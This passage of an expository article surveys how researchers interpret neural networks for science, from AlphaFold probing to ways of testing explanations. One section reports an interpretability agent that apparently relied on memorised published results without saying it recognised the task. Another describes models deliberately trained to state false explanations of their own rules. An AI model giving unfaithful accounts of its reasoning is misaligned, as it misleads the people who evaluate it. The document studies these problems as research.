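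The learned masses were off by about 9.1% on average. The errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Venus, which has no moons, because a body's mass shows up in the data only through its pull on its neighbours. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to about 1.6%.

The formula also forecast the orbits better than the network it came from. With the refitted masses, it did as well as Newton's law with the true masses. Among the orbit transformers, by contrast, the version that encoded force less well made better forecasts. Lemos and colleagues attribute the formula's advantage over the network to the search's preference for simplicity. They expect the formula, unlike the network, to hold at scales far outside the training data, such as those of galaxies.

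#### What they supplied in advance

Lemos and colleagues built a good deal of physics into the program, though not the law of gravitation or the masses. They included two of Newton's laws of motion and the assumption that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. They gave the network only relative positions, so that the law would be the same everywhere in space, and randomly rotated the data during training so that the network would learn to treat all directions alike. They used logarithms to handle the wide range of distances, and they gave the search the distance between the two bodies as a ready-made variable.

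Vafa's transformer had none of this built-in physics, and the same kind of search returned nonsensical force laws from it. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the physics, but Lemos and colleagues say their result depended on it. They think nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions. Their own assumptions, however, came from the same theory as the missing law, and someone studying a phenomenon without an established mechanics wouldn't know what to build in.

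### Distilling a large model into a small one

Many phenomena probably can't be described by a short formula. Whether a person has Alzheimer's disease may depend on hundreds of weak signals, and a researcher might be happy just to learn which ones matter. Distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a large one. In a looser version, researchers work out which properties of the input the large model relies on, then train a small, readable model on those properties alone.

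Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is an example of the looser version. The large model, Pleiades, comes from the company Prima Mente and works on the short DNA fragments that circulate in blood. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one letter of DNA or a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps regulate genes. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier that combines Pleiades's activations for a patient's many fragments into one prediction. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

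#### From nine features to eleven measurements

Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its place in the genome less well. This showed what information was available to the classifier, but not what it used. To find that out, Goodfire split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and estimated each feature's contribution from how the prediction responds to small changes in that feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

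To test whether length was useful on its own, Goodfire calculated seven statistics of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 measurements, far too many for a dataset of 81 people, so Goodfire resampled the training data 100 times and kept only the measurements that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. Eleven remained, and a logistic regression combined them into a score.

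The test cohort was 25 people from a separate study. They differed from the training cohort mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. Goodfire also built classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Inputs to the small classifier | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
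| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three, and the other two were close to guessing. But with only 25 people, the intervals are very wide, and those for length and methylation overlap a lot. The true gap could be much smaller than the one in the table. The classifier was no better than guessing on a Parkinson's dataset (0.51), so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

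It is also unclear how much accuracy is lost by simplifying the model to eleven measurements. Goodfire describes the full model's performance as comparable to that of leading protein-based tests, but gives no score in its text to compare with 0.78. Goodfire also sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in the result, which makes replication by an independent group on a larger cohort more important than usual.

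#### A finding about the model, and perhaps about the disease

Pleiades's reliance on fragment length explains how the model makes predictions, but Goodfire is clear that it may not reveal anything about Alzheimer's. Length might reflect the disease, or it might correlate with another difference between patients and controls. A disproportionate number of the selected measurements count fragments shorter than about 147 letters, the length of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools (nucleosomes) in a cell's nucleus. This would make sense if the disease disturbs how cells package their DNA, but only laboratory work can establish that.

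Goodfire presents the method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, which seems about right given the evidence. Cancer researchers already measured fragment length, but biologists had little reason to prioritise it for Alzheimer's over the other properties of DNA in blood.

### What AlphaFold predicts and what it leaves out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold, a network from the AI company DeepMind, predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence, often nearly as accurately as an experiment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes this task as one component of the protein folding problem.

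AlphaFold uses both a protein's sequence and an alignment, a collection of related sequences, mostly from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together over evolution are therefore likely to be in contact, even if far apart along the chain. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers turned to this kind of statistical evidence around 2010, as it became clear that physics calculations alone would not reach atomic accuracy.

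AlphaFold outputs a set of coordinates with confidence scores. This output doesn't show how the protein chain folds into its final shape or which forces hold that shape together. Chemistry World reports the complaint that AlphaFold sidestepped the folding problem by learning associations between sequences and known structures. Researchers who interpret the network want to know whether it nevertheless learned something about folding that its output doesn't show.

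#### Evidence that AlphaFold learned to score structures

In the standard physical account, a protein folds into the shape with the lowest free energy. A program that predicts structures this way has to score the energy of any given shape and search an astronomical number of shapes for the one with the lowest energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold had learned to score shapes on its own and needed the alignment only for the search. They use "energy" loosely, for any function whose value is best near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape.

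Their test removed the alignment. They took 133 proteins with known structures and thousands of "decoys" for each, which are candidate structures of varying quality. For each decoy, they gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and the decoy as a template, a slot that normally holds the known structure of a related protein. They hid the amino acids in the decoy, because AlphaFold became overconfident when these matched the target sequence. They then multiplied three numbers:

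decoy score = confidence in each part × confidence in the overall shape × similarity of the output to the decoy

The similarity term is necessary because AlphaFold's confidence applies to its own output, which may differ from the decoy.

The average rank correlation between these scores and the quality of the decoys was 0.925, and it would have been far lower if AlphaFold could not tell whether a sequence suits a shape. The correlation was 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built to rate structures, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function of a program called Rosetta. Yet AlphaFold could recognise good structures that it could not find, since its own predictions had an average TM-score of only 0.408 when it had neither an alignment nor a decoy. (TM-score measures the similarity of two structures, and a value above 0.5 generally means that they share the same overall fold.)

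This supports the split between scoring and searching. Roney and Ovchinnikov also used that split by linking two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose structures and the other to score them. Without any alignments, the linked copies substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

#### How physical is the learned function?

A function can rank decoys well without resembling the physics. Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani (2022), in *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics*, take the result to mean that AlphaFold's predictions reflect the physical interactions between amino acids. They add that if scientists could make the implicit laws explicit, they could apply them to problems outside the network's training. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) also reports evidence of a learned energy function, though this function is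 unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima, that is, close to stable structures.

The strongest evidence against the idea that AlphaFold learned the physics of protein folding comes from altering the amino acid sequence. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on 200 proteins after replacing between 5% and 70% of their amino acids with ones that should do the most damage. AlphaFold 3's predictions hardly changed. Even with 40% of the amino acids replaced, its predictions for single-chain proteins kept the original fold on average. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction.

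Nobody has measured the real structure of most of these mutants, so the claim that AlphaFold 3 is wrong rests on what biochemists would expect. But Feldman and colleagues also tested 15 proteins that experiments had shown to change fold when particular regions mutate. When they mutated those regions, the predicted structures again stayed much the same.

The researchers suspect that AlphaFold relies on memorised structures. One of their results fits this explanation less well, because proteins without a close relative in the training data behaved like the others. Memorisation could still be responsible, since proteins with quite different sequences can share a fold.

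The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Roney and Ovchinnikov kept the natural sequence and varied the structure, while Feldman and colleagues varied the sequence. A network could have learned which shapes suit natural sequences without learning what each amino acid contributes to stability. But AlphaFold must be somewhat sensitive to the amino acids. When Roney and Ovchinnikov ran it in reverse to design sequences for a given shape, the designs matched the natural sequence at 29.1% of positions, about as many as with energy-based design programs.

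### Looking inside AlphaFold

These experiments use only AlphaFold's outputs to infer what it learned. In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) instead studied the activations of OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2. OpenFold holds a list of activations for every pair of amino acids and updates it in each of 48 layers. At every layer, they trained probes to read the distance between the two amino acids in the network's final predicted structure.

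The R² of a linear probe rose from 0.50 at the start to 0.83 around layer 18, stayed almost level until layer 33, and climbed to 0.93 by the end. The three-dimensional structures that Khire and colleagues rebuilt from the distances already had the right overall fold by layer 9. The network evidently forms the rough shape in its early layers and adds the details later.

They also checked whether the distances were geometrically possible. For any three points A, B and C, the distance from A to C can't exceed the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. AlphaFold's designers included operations that link triples of amino acids to encourage this consistency, but violations rose, fell, rose again and fell again through the network. Khire and colleagues switched off components over different ranges of layers and found that some become essential at around the points where the pattern changes.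 They propose that the network draws on evolutionary information and then corrects the geometry, and that it does this twice.

This remains a hypothesis. When the researchers shuffled the probes' errors among pairs at similar distances, the violations became much more frequent but still rose and fell in a similar way from layer to layer, so the pattern may partly reflect how accurate the probes are at each layer. They also tested only proteins that OpenFold predicts well.

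#### Weakening the network to see what breaks

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, tried to get closer to folding itself. AlphaFold normally gives one stable structure, but Mehta, an independent researcher, asked whether its weights also encode the partly unfolded shapes around that structure. The method replaces each table of weights W in the first d layers with

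W′ = λ · G(W)

where G blurs each weight slightly with its neighbours and λ shrinks them all. In the main experiments λ was 0.75. The shrinking accounts for more than 99% of the change.

The main test case was ubiquitin, a small protein whose folding researchers have studied for decades. Weakening up to 20 of the 48 layers made almost no difference, except that weakening exactly the first three caused a collapse, which Mehta can't fully explain. Beyond about 22 layers, the predicted structure began to break down in a consistent order. Mehta divided the contacts between amino acids into three groups taken from the experimental literature. In 84 of 192 combinations of blur and shrinkage, all three groups broke, but not all at once. In all 84, the group that experiments had found least stable broke first, and no group outlasted the most stable one.

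Random noise of the same total size produced physically impossible structures with broken chains in 80% of runs. Mehta's method did so in 18% of runs, and the breaks were nearly always a single stretched bond.

Results for two other proteins were less clear. KaiB can switch between two folds, but AlphaFold predicts only one. None of the 71,775 structures Mehta generated from weakened and intact networks had the other fold. The third protein, α-synuclein, has no fixed shape. AlphaFold's five separately trained versions gave closely matching results for ubiquitin but five different ranges of shapes for α-synuclein. The measure of the protein's compactness varied by 14.6% between versions, compared with 2.3% for ubiquitin. This looks like the Rashomon effect again, with the versions differing where the data don't determine an answer.

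Mehta calls the physical interpretation well supported but unproven, and does not rule out that the network merely degrades gradually. The noise comparison doesn't settle this, because shrinking every weight by the same factor preserves the proportions between weights that noise destroys, so it isn't surprising that shrinking does gentler damage. A gently weakened network might first lose the predictions it makes least confidently. The contacts that broke first lie in the region that is also most mobile in experiments, so a network trained on experimental structures could well predict that region less confidently.

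The 84 agreeing combinations are also weaker evidence than 84 independent results would be, since they are all variations of one procedure on one protein. The order of breakage does not describe folding in time, because each structure is a separate prediction. Mehta claims that the order matches the stability of the contacts, not the path by which ubiquitin folds.

### What someone has to guess beforehand

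Symbolic regression can only return formulas made from the variables and operations on its list. Lemos and colleagues allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which are enough for an inverse-square law but not for a force that varies as a sine wave. No list of operations could have produced a force that depends on three bodies at once, because the network passed only pairs of bodies to the search. A bad guess about what to include tends to be easy to spot, since the best formula either fits poorly or becomes very long.

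Distillation requires researchers to guess which properties to measure. With the sparse autoencoder, Goodfire didn't have to guess which features mattered to the classifier, but the features had no labels, and someone had to think of comparing them with fragment length. The length classifier then used only statistics of fragment length, in regions that researchers had picked because their methylation differs between cell types. It could not use any other pattern that Pleiades had found. The natural way to find out how much the length classifier misses is to compare its accuracy with the full model's on the same patients.

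To use a probe, researchers have to name the exact quantity they are looking for, and a failure is hard to interpret. The network may not represent the quantity, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong version of it, as happened when Othello probes looked for black and white discs. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) shows that researchers' guesses also limit what they can learn from a success. To interpret a network that had learned about gravity, the researchers fitted a flat plane to its internal variables as a function of distance and velocity, and concluded that the network uses linear combinations of the two. A plane can represent only linear combinations, so a curved relationship would have appeared only as a poor fit.

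Mehta's method weakens the network and records what happens, so it needs no target quantity. Researchers must then guess what the results correspond to. For ubiquitin, decades of experiments supplied the three groups of contacts and the order in which they should break. The method would also give an order for a protein that nobody had studied, but researchers would have nothing to compare it with.

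## How to test an explanation of a network

An explanation of a model implies predictions about the model's outputs, which researchers can check. Suppose a network classifies 500 photographs of wolves and 500 of dogs, labeling a photograph "wolf" if it contains snow and "dog" otherwise. Snow appears in 475 of the wolf photographs and 25 of the dog photographs, so 95% of the labels are correct. Anyone who saw only the labels would probably conclude that the network detects wolves. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and some of the standard tests provide little evidence against it.

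### Agreement on ordinary inputs

The simplest test is to use the explanation to predict the network's output on each input, and count the matches:

agreement = number of inputs where the prediction matches the network's output / number of inputs

The explanation "it detects wolves" predicts "wolf" for every wolf and "dog" for every dog. These predictions match the network's output for the 475 wolves in snow and the 475 dogs without snow, or 950 of 1,000 cases (95%). The explanation "it detects snow" would score 100%. But a short phrase hardly ever describes a real network perfectly, so most people would be very happy with 95%.

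The test catches explanations, such as "it detects pictures taken at night", that are wrong about many typical inputs. Like held-out accuracy, it misses mistakes about properties that usually occur together.

Researchers often weaken the test further by looking only at inputs that produce a strong response. To check a description of a single unit, they show people the inputs that activate it most and ask whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description. Its example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

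| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that also activate the unit. Overlap is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. The description "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, but only "pet" has perfect overlap.

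Oikarinen and colleagues built two sanity checks on this idea. A measure should give a lower score when they randomly delete half of a correct description's labels, which makes the description too narrow, and when they add wrong labels, which makes it too broad. Only five of the 18 measures they tested, including overlap and Pearson correlation, passed both checks. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. In the wolf example, the overlap between "wolf" photographs and "wolf" answers is 475/525, or 0.90, because few pictures show wolves without snow or snow without wolves, and a better measure doesn't help much with so few of these pictures.

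### The simulation score

Many units inside a network output a graded activation, so a count of matches loses information. In 2023 a team at OpenAI introduced a test for descriptions of such units, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out step by step. An explainer reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description. Another language model, the simulator, then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations:

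r = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ · σ_c)

where aᵢ is the real activation on token i, cᵢ is the predicted one, ā and c̄ are their averages, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

The simulation score is lower when a description identifies the right inputs but gets their relative strength wrong. It doesn't depend on scale, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with real activations of 10, 20 and 30. Like agreement, it can be high even when the explanation is false. If "wolf" counts as 1 and "dog" as 0, the false explanation of the wolf network scores 0.9.

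The score depends heavily on the choice of text. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. The OpenAI team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activate the neuron. Such mixtures fail the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues. For example, suppose the random pictures for the pet unit mostly show cars and buildings. "Pet" and "animal" then lead to the same predictions, so the broader description gets the same score.

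A low score can also result from poor simulation, since the OpenAI team's simulators did not perform as well as people. A high score could be misleading if the explainer chose words that help the simulator but mean little to a human reader. The team checked for this by asking people to compare explanations, and people preferred those with higher scores.

### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test checks whether the explanation predicts the network's output on altered inputs. Suppose someone edits the photographs so that every dog stands in snow and no wolf does. The network now labels all 500 dogs "wolf" and all 500 wolves "dog", whereas the explanation "it detects wolves" predicts the reverse. Agreement between the explanation and the network falls from 95% to 0%. In the original set, the explanation already failed on all 25 wolves without snow and all 25 dogs in snow, but those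 were only 5% of the pictures.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, developed a version of this test for language models that explain their own answers. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and gives a reason. A second language model, the observer, sees this answer and predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

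gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

An observer who is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them has a gain of 5 percentage points. The normalised gain is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which means the explanations removed a quarter of the errors. The observer could reach most of the 85% by assuming that small changes don't affect the answer, so without the baseline that figure would make the explanations look more useful than they are. A negative gain means that the explanations mislead on average, but some can mislead even when the gain is positive. Mayne and colleagues used five observers, and 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five to the wrong prediction.

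The result depends heavily on which alterations researchers choose. If they change only one property at a time, they can miss that a network needs both snow and trees before it answers "wolf". Random edits can produce nonsense, such as a patient whose medical details contradict one another. A question very different from the original may test the observer's general knowledge rather than the explanation. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. To predict whether it will also answer that a pea is as heavy as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

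Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems by using real records from the same dataset that differ in at most two attributes. But these records also preserve the dataset's correlations. If every wolf in the collection had stood in snow and no dog had, no photograph in it could have shown that the explanation "it detects wolves" was false, so someone would have had to edit a photograph to test it.

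Passing a counterfactual test only rules out the alternatives that someone thought to test. For example, "it detects snow" and "it detects white ground" give the same predictions for snow and grass, so a test needs another case, such as a white beach, to distinguish them. The test also uses only outputs, so it can't show how the network computes them.

### Intervention

To test a claim about a network's internal workings, researchers have to change something inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for three properties that such an experiment can measure. Let S be a set of units that supposedly detects snow, and let M be the network's score for "wolf" on snowy pictures. Researchers "replace" units by overwriting their activations with reference values, such as their averages.

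necessity = 1 − (average M with S replaced / average M in the intact network)

sufficiency = average M with everything except S replaced / average M in the intact network

specificity = size of the effect on this behaviour / total size of the effects on this and other behaviours

If replacing S lowers the average score from 0.8 to 0.2, necessity is 0.75. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing this with replacing a random set of the same size, because damage to almost any large part of a network can lower its performance. If replacing S also stops the network from recognising cats and cars, S has low specificity and probably does something more general than detect snow.

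High values for all three would show that S matters to the answer, but not that it represents snow, since units that detect wolves could give similar values. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one input into the network's run on another. They run the network on a wolf standing on grass, which it normally labels "dog", but replace S's activations with those from a dog in snow. If S represents snow, the answer should change to "wolf". If S represents the animal, the answer should remain "dog".

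Causal scrubbing applies the same idea to inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. If S represents only snow, researchers should be able to swap its activations between any two snowy pictures without affecting the network's behaviour.

The OpenAI team's version tests the written description itself. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team replaced a neuron's activations with those the simulator predicted from the description, then measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For comparison, the team also replaced the neuron's activations with its average activation.

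ablation score = 1 − (change caused by predicted activations / change caused by the average activation)

A score of 1 means the predicted activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. The team treated this score as the better test but mostly used the correlation, which took much less computation. Huang and colleagues objected in 2023 that researchers need interventions, not just predictions of activations, to evaluate explanations properly.

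Interventions can also miss real mechanisms. If two groups of units both detect snow and either is enough to produce the answer "wolf", replacing one group doesn't change the answer. That group's necessity is then 0, even though it detects snow and contributes to the answer. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on such redundant pathways, which makes it hard to find components that are strictly necessary and sufficient.

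### Recovery of a planted rule

With an ordinary network, nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. Experimenters can get around this by choosing a rule, building a system that follows it, and checking whether an explainer finds the rule. They could, for example, train a network on photographs labelled only by whether they contain snow. The score is the share of planted rules that the explainer recovers:

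recovery rate = planted rules correctly described / planted rules tested

This catches methods that produce convincing but false explanations. It evaluates the method but not the method's explanation of any particular ordinary network, whose workings may be much messier than a planted rule. A planted test can also be too easy. In one experiment, a method called SASC recovered 88% of the planted descriptions. But the texts it searched came from the same dataset as those descriptions, and Atkinson and Feucht suspect that this inflated the result.

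#### FIND

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced more than 2,000 functions with known rules. Some did arithmetic or rearranged letters, and others responded to words on a particular subject. One returned a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country was in South America. An explainer could choose inputs and see the outputs, but could not see the code.

The best explainer, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general pattern but missed an exception in one part of the range. It failed partly because it tended to test common words first, such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds only to spiders and their relatives. When the researchers gave it ten words to start with, two of them relevant, its success rate on functions of this type rose from 56% to 89%.

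These rates are for models from 2023. Later benchmarks use different models and a different task. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), the explainer tries to identify a hidden program, formal language (a set of strings that follow given rules) or equation. It starts with ten observations and can then run up to 50 rounds of its own experiments.

#### Rules planted in language models

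In FIND, only the functions' outputs are visible, so the benchmark can't test whether access to a network's activations helps. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 720 small language models to follow hidden decision trees. Each model was given ten facts about, for example, a car, and answered yes or no to whether to buy it. The hidden tree used between one and four of these facts.

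They also controlled what the models said about themselves. They trained a third of the models to explain the true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to explain confidently with a false rule based on entirely different facts. Otherwise, a tool for inspecting activations might seem to work when the model would simply have stated its rule if asked. Zhong and colleagues express the tool's possible contribution as a bound:

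best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer for someone who already knows the examples, the model's explanation and the new input. If the explanation already reveals the rule, even a perfect tool can add almost nothing, so I is close to zero.

In the experiment, GPT-5.1 saw ten of a trained model's answers, plus one other source of information in some conditions, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the average percentage of its predictions that matched the trained model's answers.

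| Extra information | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching traces an answer back through the network to estimate how much each part of the input contributed. It was the most useful of the tools, but less useful than a model's true explanation. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which is meant to follow the chain of features behind an answer, did not reliably help.

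To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores that several of the tools gave to each fact. With relevance patching, 56% of the variation in scores reflected whether the hidden rule used the fact, and only 3% reflected which fact it was. For the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens mostly detected that the input mentioned a fact such as a car's colour, whether or not that fact affected the answer.

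Even the gain from relevance patching is modest. A simple program with no access to activations did nearly as well, at 78.5% on the models with false explanations. The program was built using the fact that the rules were decision trees, and it took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. For rules that used four facts, every method was right only about 57–61% of the time. These were small models with artificial rules, and the explainers couldn't choose their own questions. Zhong and colleagues argue that the task nevertheless favoured the tools, so the poor results are a bad sign for harder cases.

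### Explainers that already know the answer

Researchers can also test an automated explainer by asking it to repeat an analysis that people have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this with six studies of circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received a circuit's components and had to work out what each one does. It proposed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and revised them, making 6,382 tool calls in all. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions with the published ones.

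The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers. But one of the six tasks came from a famous study of the circuit that GPT-2, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experimental results or web access. Claude's answer listed the published components by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the analysis from memory.

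The agent's work showed no obvious sign of this. It did not mention recognising the task, it rarely used the original paper's terms, and its answers were imperfect even though the underlying model could recite the right ones. On another task, Claude wrote that it didn't know the published circuit, but given only an example sentence, it guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

To see whether the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the agent saw them:

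reported result = (1 − α) · real result + α · scrambled result

An agent that only recited the published analysis would be equally accurate at every α. Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent was using its data. Below that level accuracy barely changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern or because it was relying on memory. The drop also doesn't show how much memory helped when the data were clean, since an agent could use both memory and the data, and follow the data when the two clearly conflict.

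Haklay and colleagues want future comparisons to account for both memorisation and informed guessing. Asking the explainer and the judge what they already know helps, but the guessed mechanism shows that a denial proves little. A better baseline would have the explainer write descriptions from the task alone, then give credit only for what the experiments add. The safest option is to test on a system whose explanation is in no training text. The decision trees of Zhong and colleagues qualify because the researchers drew them at random, which also means that common sense about buying cars doesn't help. The researchers have since released the models, so later tests will need new rules or an experiment that nobody has run yet, such as a new brain recording.

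Published analyses can also be wrong. One study had labelled a component as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the component on 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An explainer scored against that label would lose marks for contradicting it, even though its answer was defensible.

They therefore propose a test that needs no human labels. It applies to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in a transformer. Each head has one part that selects which tokens to read and another that determines what information to pass on. If two heads do the same job, swapping these parts between them should hardly change the model's output. The distance between two heads is

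distance = ½ · (√D_read + √D_pass)

where D_read and D_pass measure how much the output probabilities change after each swap. Heads that an explainer groups together should be close to one another and far from the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's averages were in between, from −0.13 to 0.07. This checks which heads belong together, but a correct group can still have a false description.

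### One language model grading another

Evaluations often use one language model to write explanations and another to grade them, because human graders are slow and expensive. The more often the grader approves false explanations, the weaker its approval is as evidence that an explanation is true. Suppose half of the explanations are true and the grader approves 90% of those. If it approves only 10% of the false ones, an approved explanation has a 90% chance of being true. If it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the explanations and approves 60% of the false ones, the chance is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

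Language models are likely to share misconceptions because developers train them on much of the same text and reward them for similar qualities. Claude and GPT-5 come from different companies, yet both could recall the GPT-2 circuit. The two models may also see the same misleading evidence. A grader that looks at the 500 pictures labelled "wolf" will find 475 wolves and will probably approve the explanation "it detects wolves".

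FIND offers a rough measure of how lenient such grading can be. Schwettmann and colleagues gave a language model GPT-4's description of a function and three input-output pairs, and asked which pair fitted the description. GPT-4's descriptions of functions on strings of letters scored 82%, compared with about 33% for guessing. When the researchers instead ran the code GPT-4 had written for these functions, only 23% of the functions counted as correct. Some of the gap may arise because exact code is harder to write than a description, but Schwettmann and colleagues also say that their language test is more forgiving of vague or slightly wrong descriptions.

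They had already avoided a looser method, in which a language model reads two descriptions and rates how well they agree, because it was less sensitive to differences such as "transportation" versus "road transportation". *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* uses such ratings for programs and formal languages. One version of GPT-4o writes the description and another rates it from 0 to 10, though this grader can at least compare the description with the planted rule. For equations, the benchmark instead measures the numerical error in the parameters.

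A language model can help evaluate an explanation without deciding its score. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4.1 only applied the rule that GPT-5.1 had written, and its predictions were scored against the trained model's answers. If the rule had been false, the predictions would have been wrong and the score low, even if both language models had judged the rule correct.

Comparing a grader with people is a weaker safeguard, because people can also find a false explanation convincing. The FIND grader's judgements correlated highly with those of human volunteers, which is good evidence that it reads descriptions much as people do. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which develops models for AI agents to interpret, acknowledges that its language-model tests may not measure how understandable a model is to people. Scores on those tests did correlate strongly with agents' performance on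 later tasks, so they capture something useful to the agents.

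## Language models that write theories from a predictor's successes

Some researchers now have language models write theories about people, using an accurate but opaque predictor as a guide. Unlike an explanation of the predictor itself, these theories have to match what people do. The predictor shows which outcomes are predictable, and the language model writes a short, readable explanation of them. The explanation can be a program or a phrase in English, whereas symbolic regression produces only formulas.

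### A predictor of human choices

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of experiment. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to cover many kinds with one model. They gathered 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, into a dataset called Psych-101, and wrote out each participant's session in plain English. A session from a gambling experiment, for example, lists the buttons a person pressed and the points that followed. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it. They computed the loss only on the human choices, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions.

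They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice a person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 on people outside the training data, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the person's choice, compared with 57% for a score of 0.56.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
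| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The logic result is less impressive than it looks, because the questions came from material based on the US law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. A blind guess among five scores 1.61.

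These figures measure how well Centaur predicts a person's next choice from their real earlier choices. Musslick (2025) regards the ability to generate behaviour as another hallmark of cognitive models. In the Centaur paper, Binz and colleagues tested this ability by feeding the model's own choices back into it in simulated experiments. In a two-stage reward task, some simulated sessions looked like planning, some like repeating whatever had been rewarded, and some like a mixture of the two. Human sessions show the same range.

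### Finding what a theory misses

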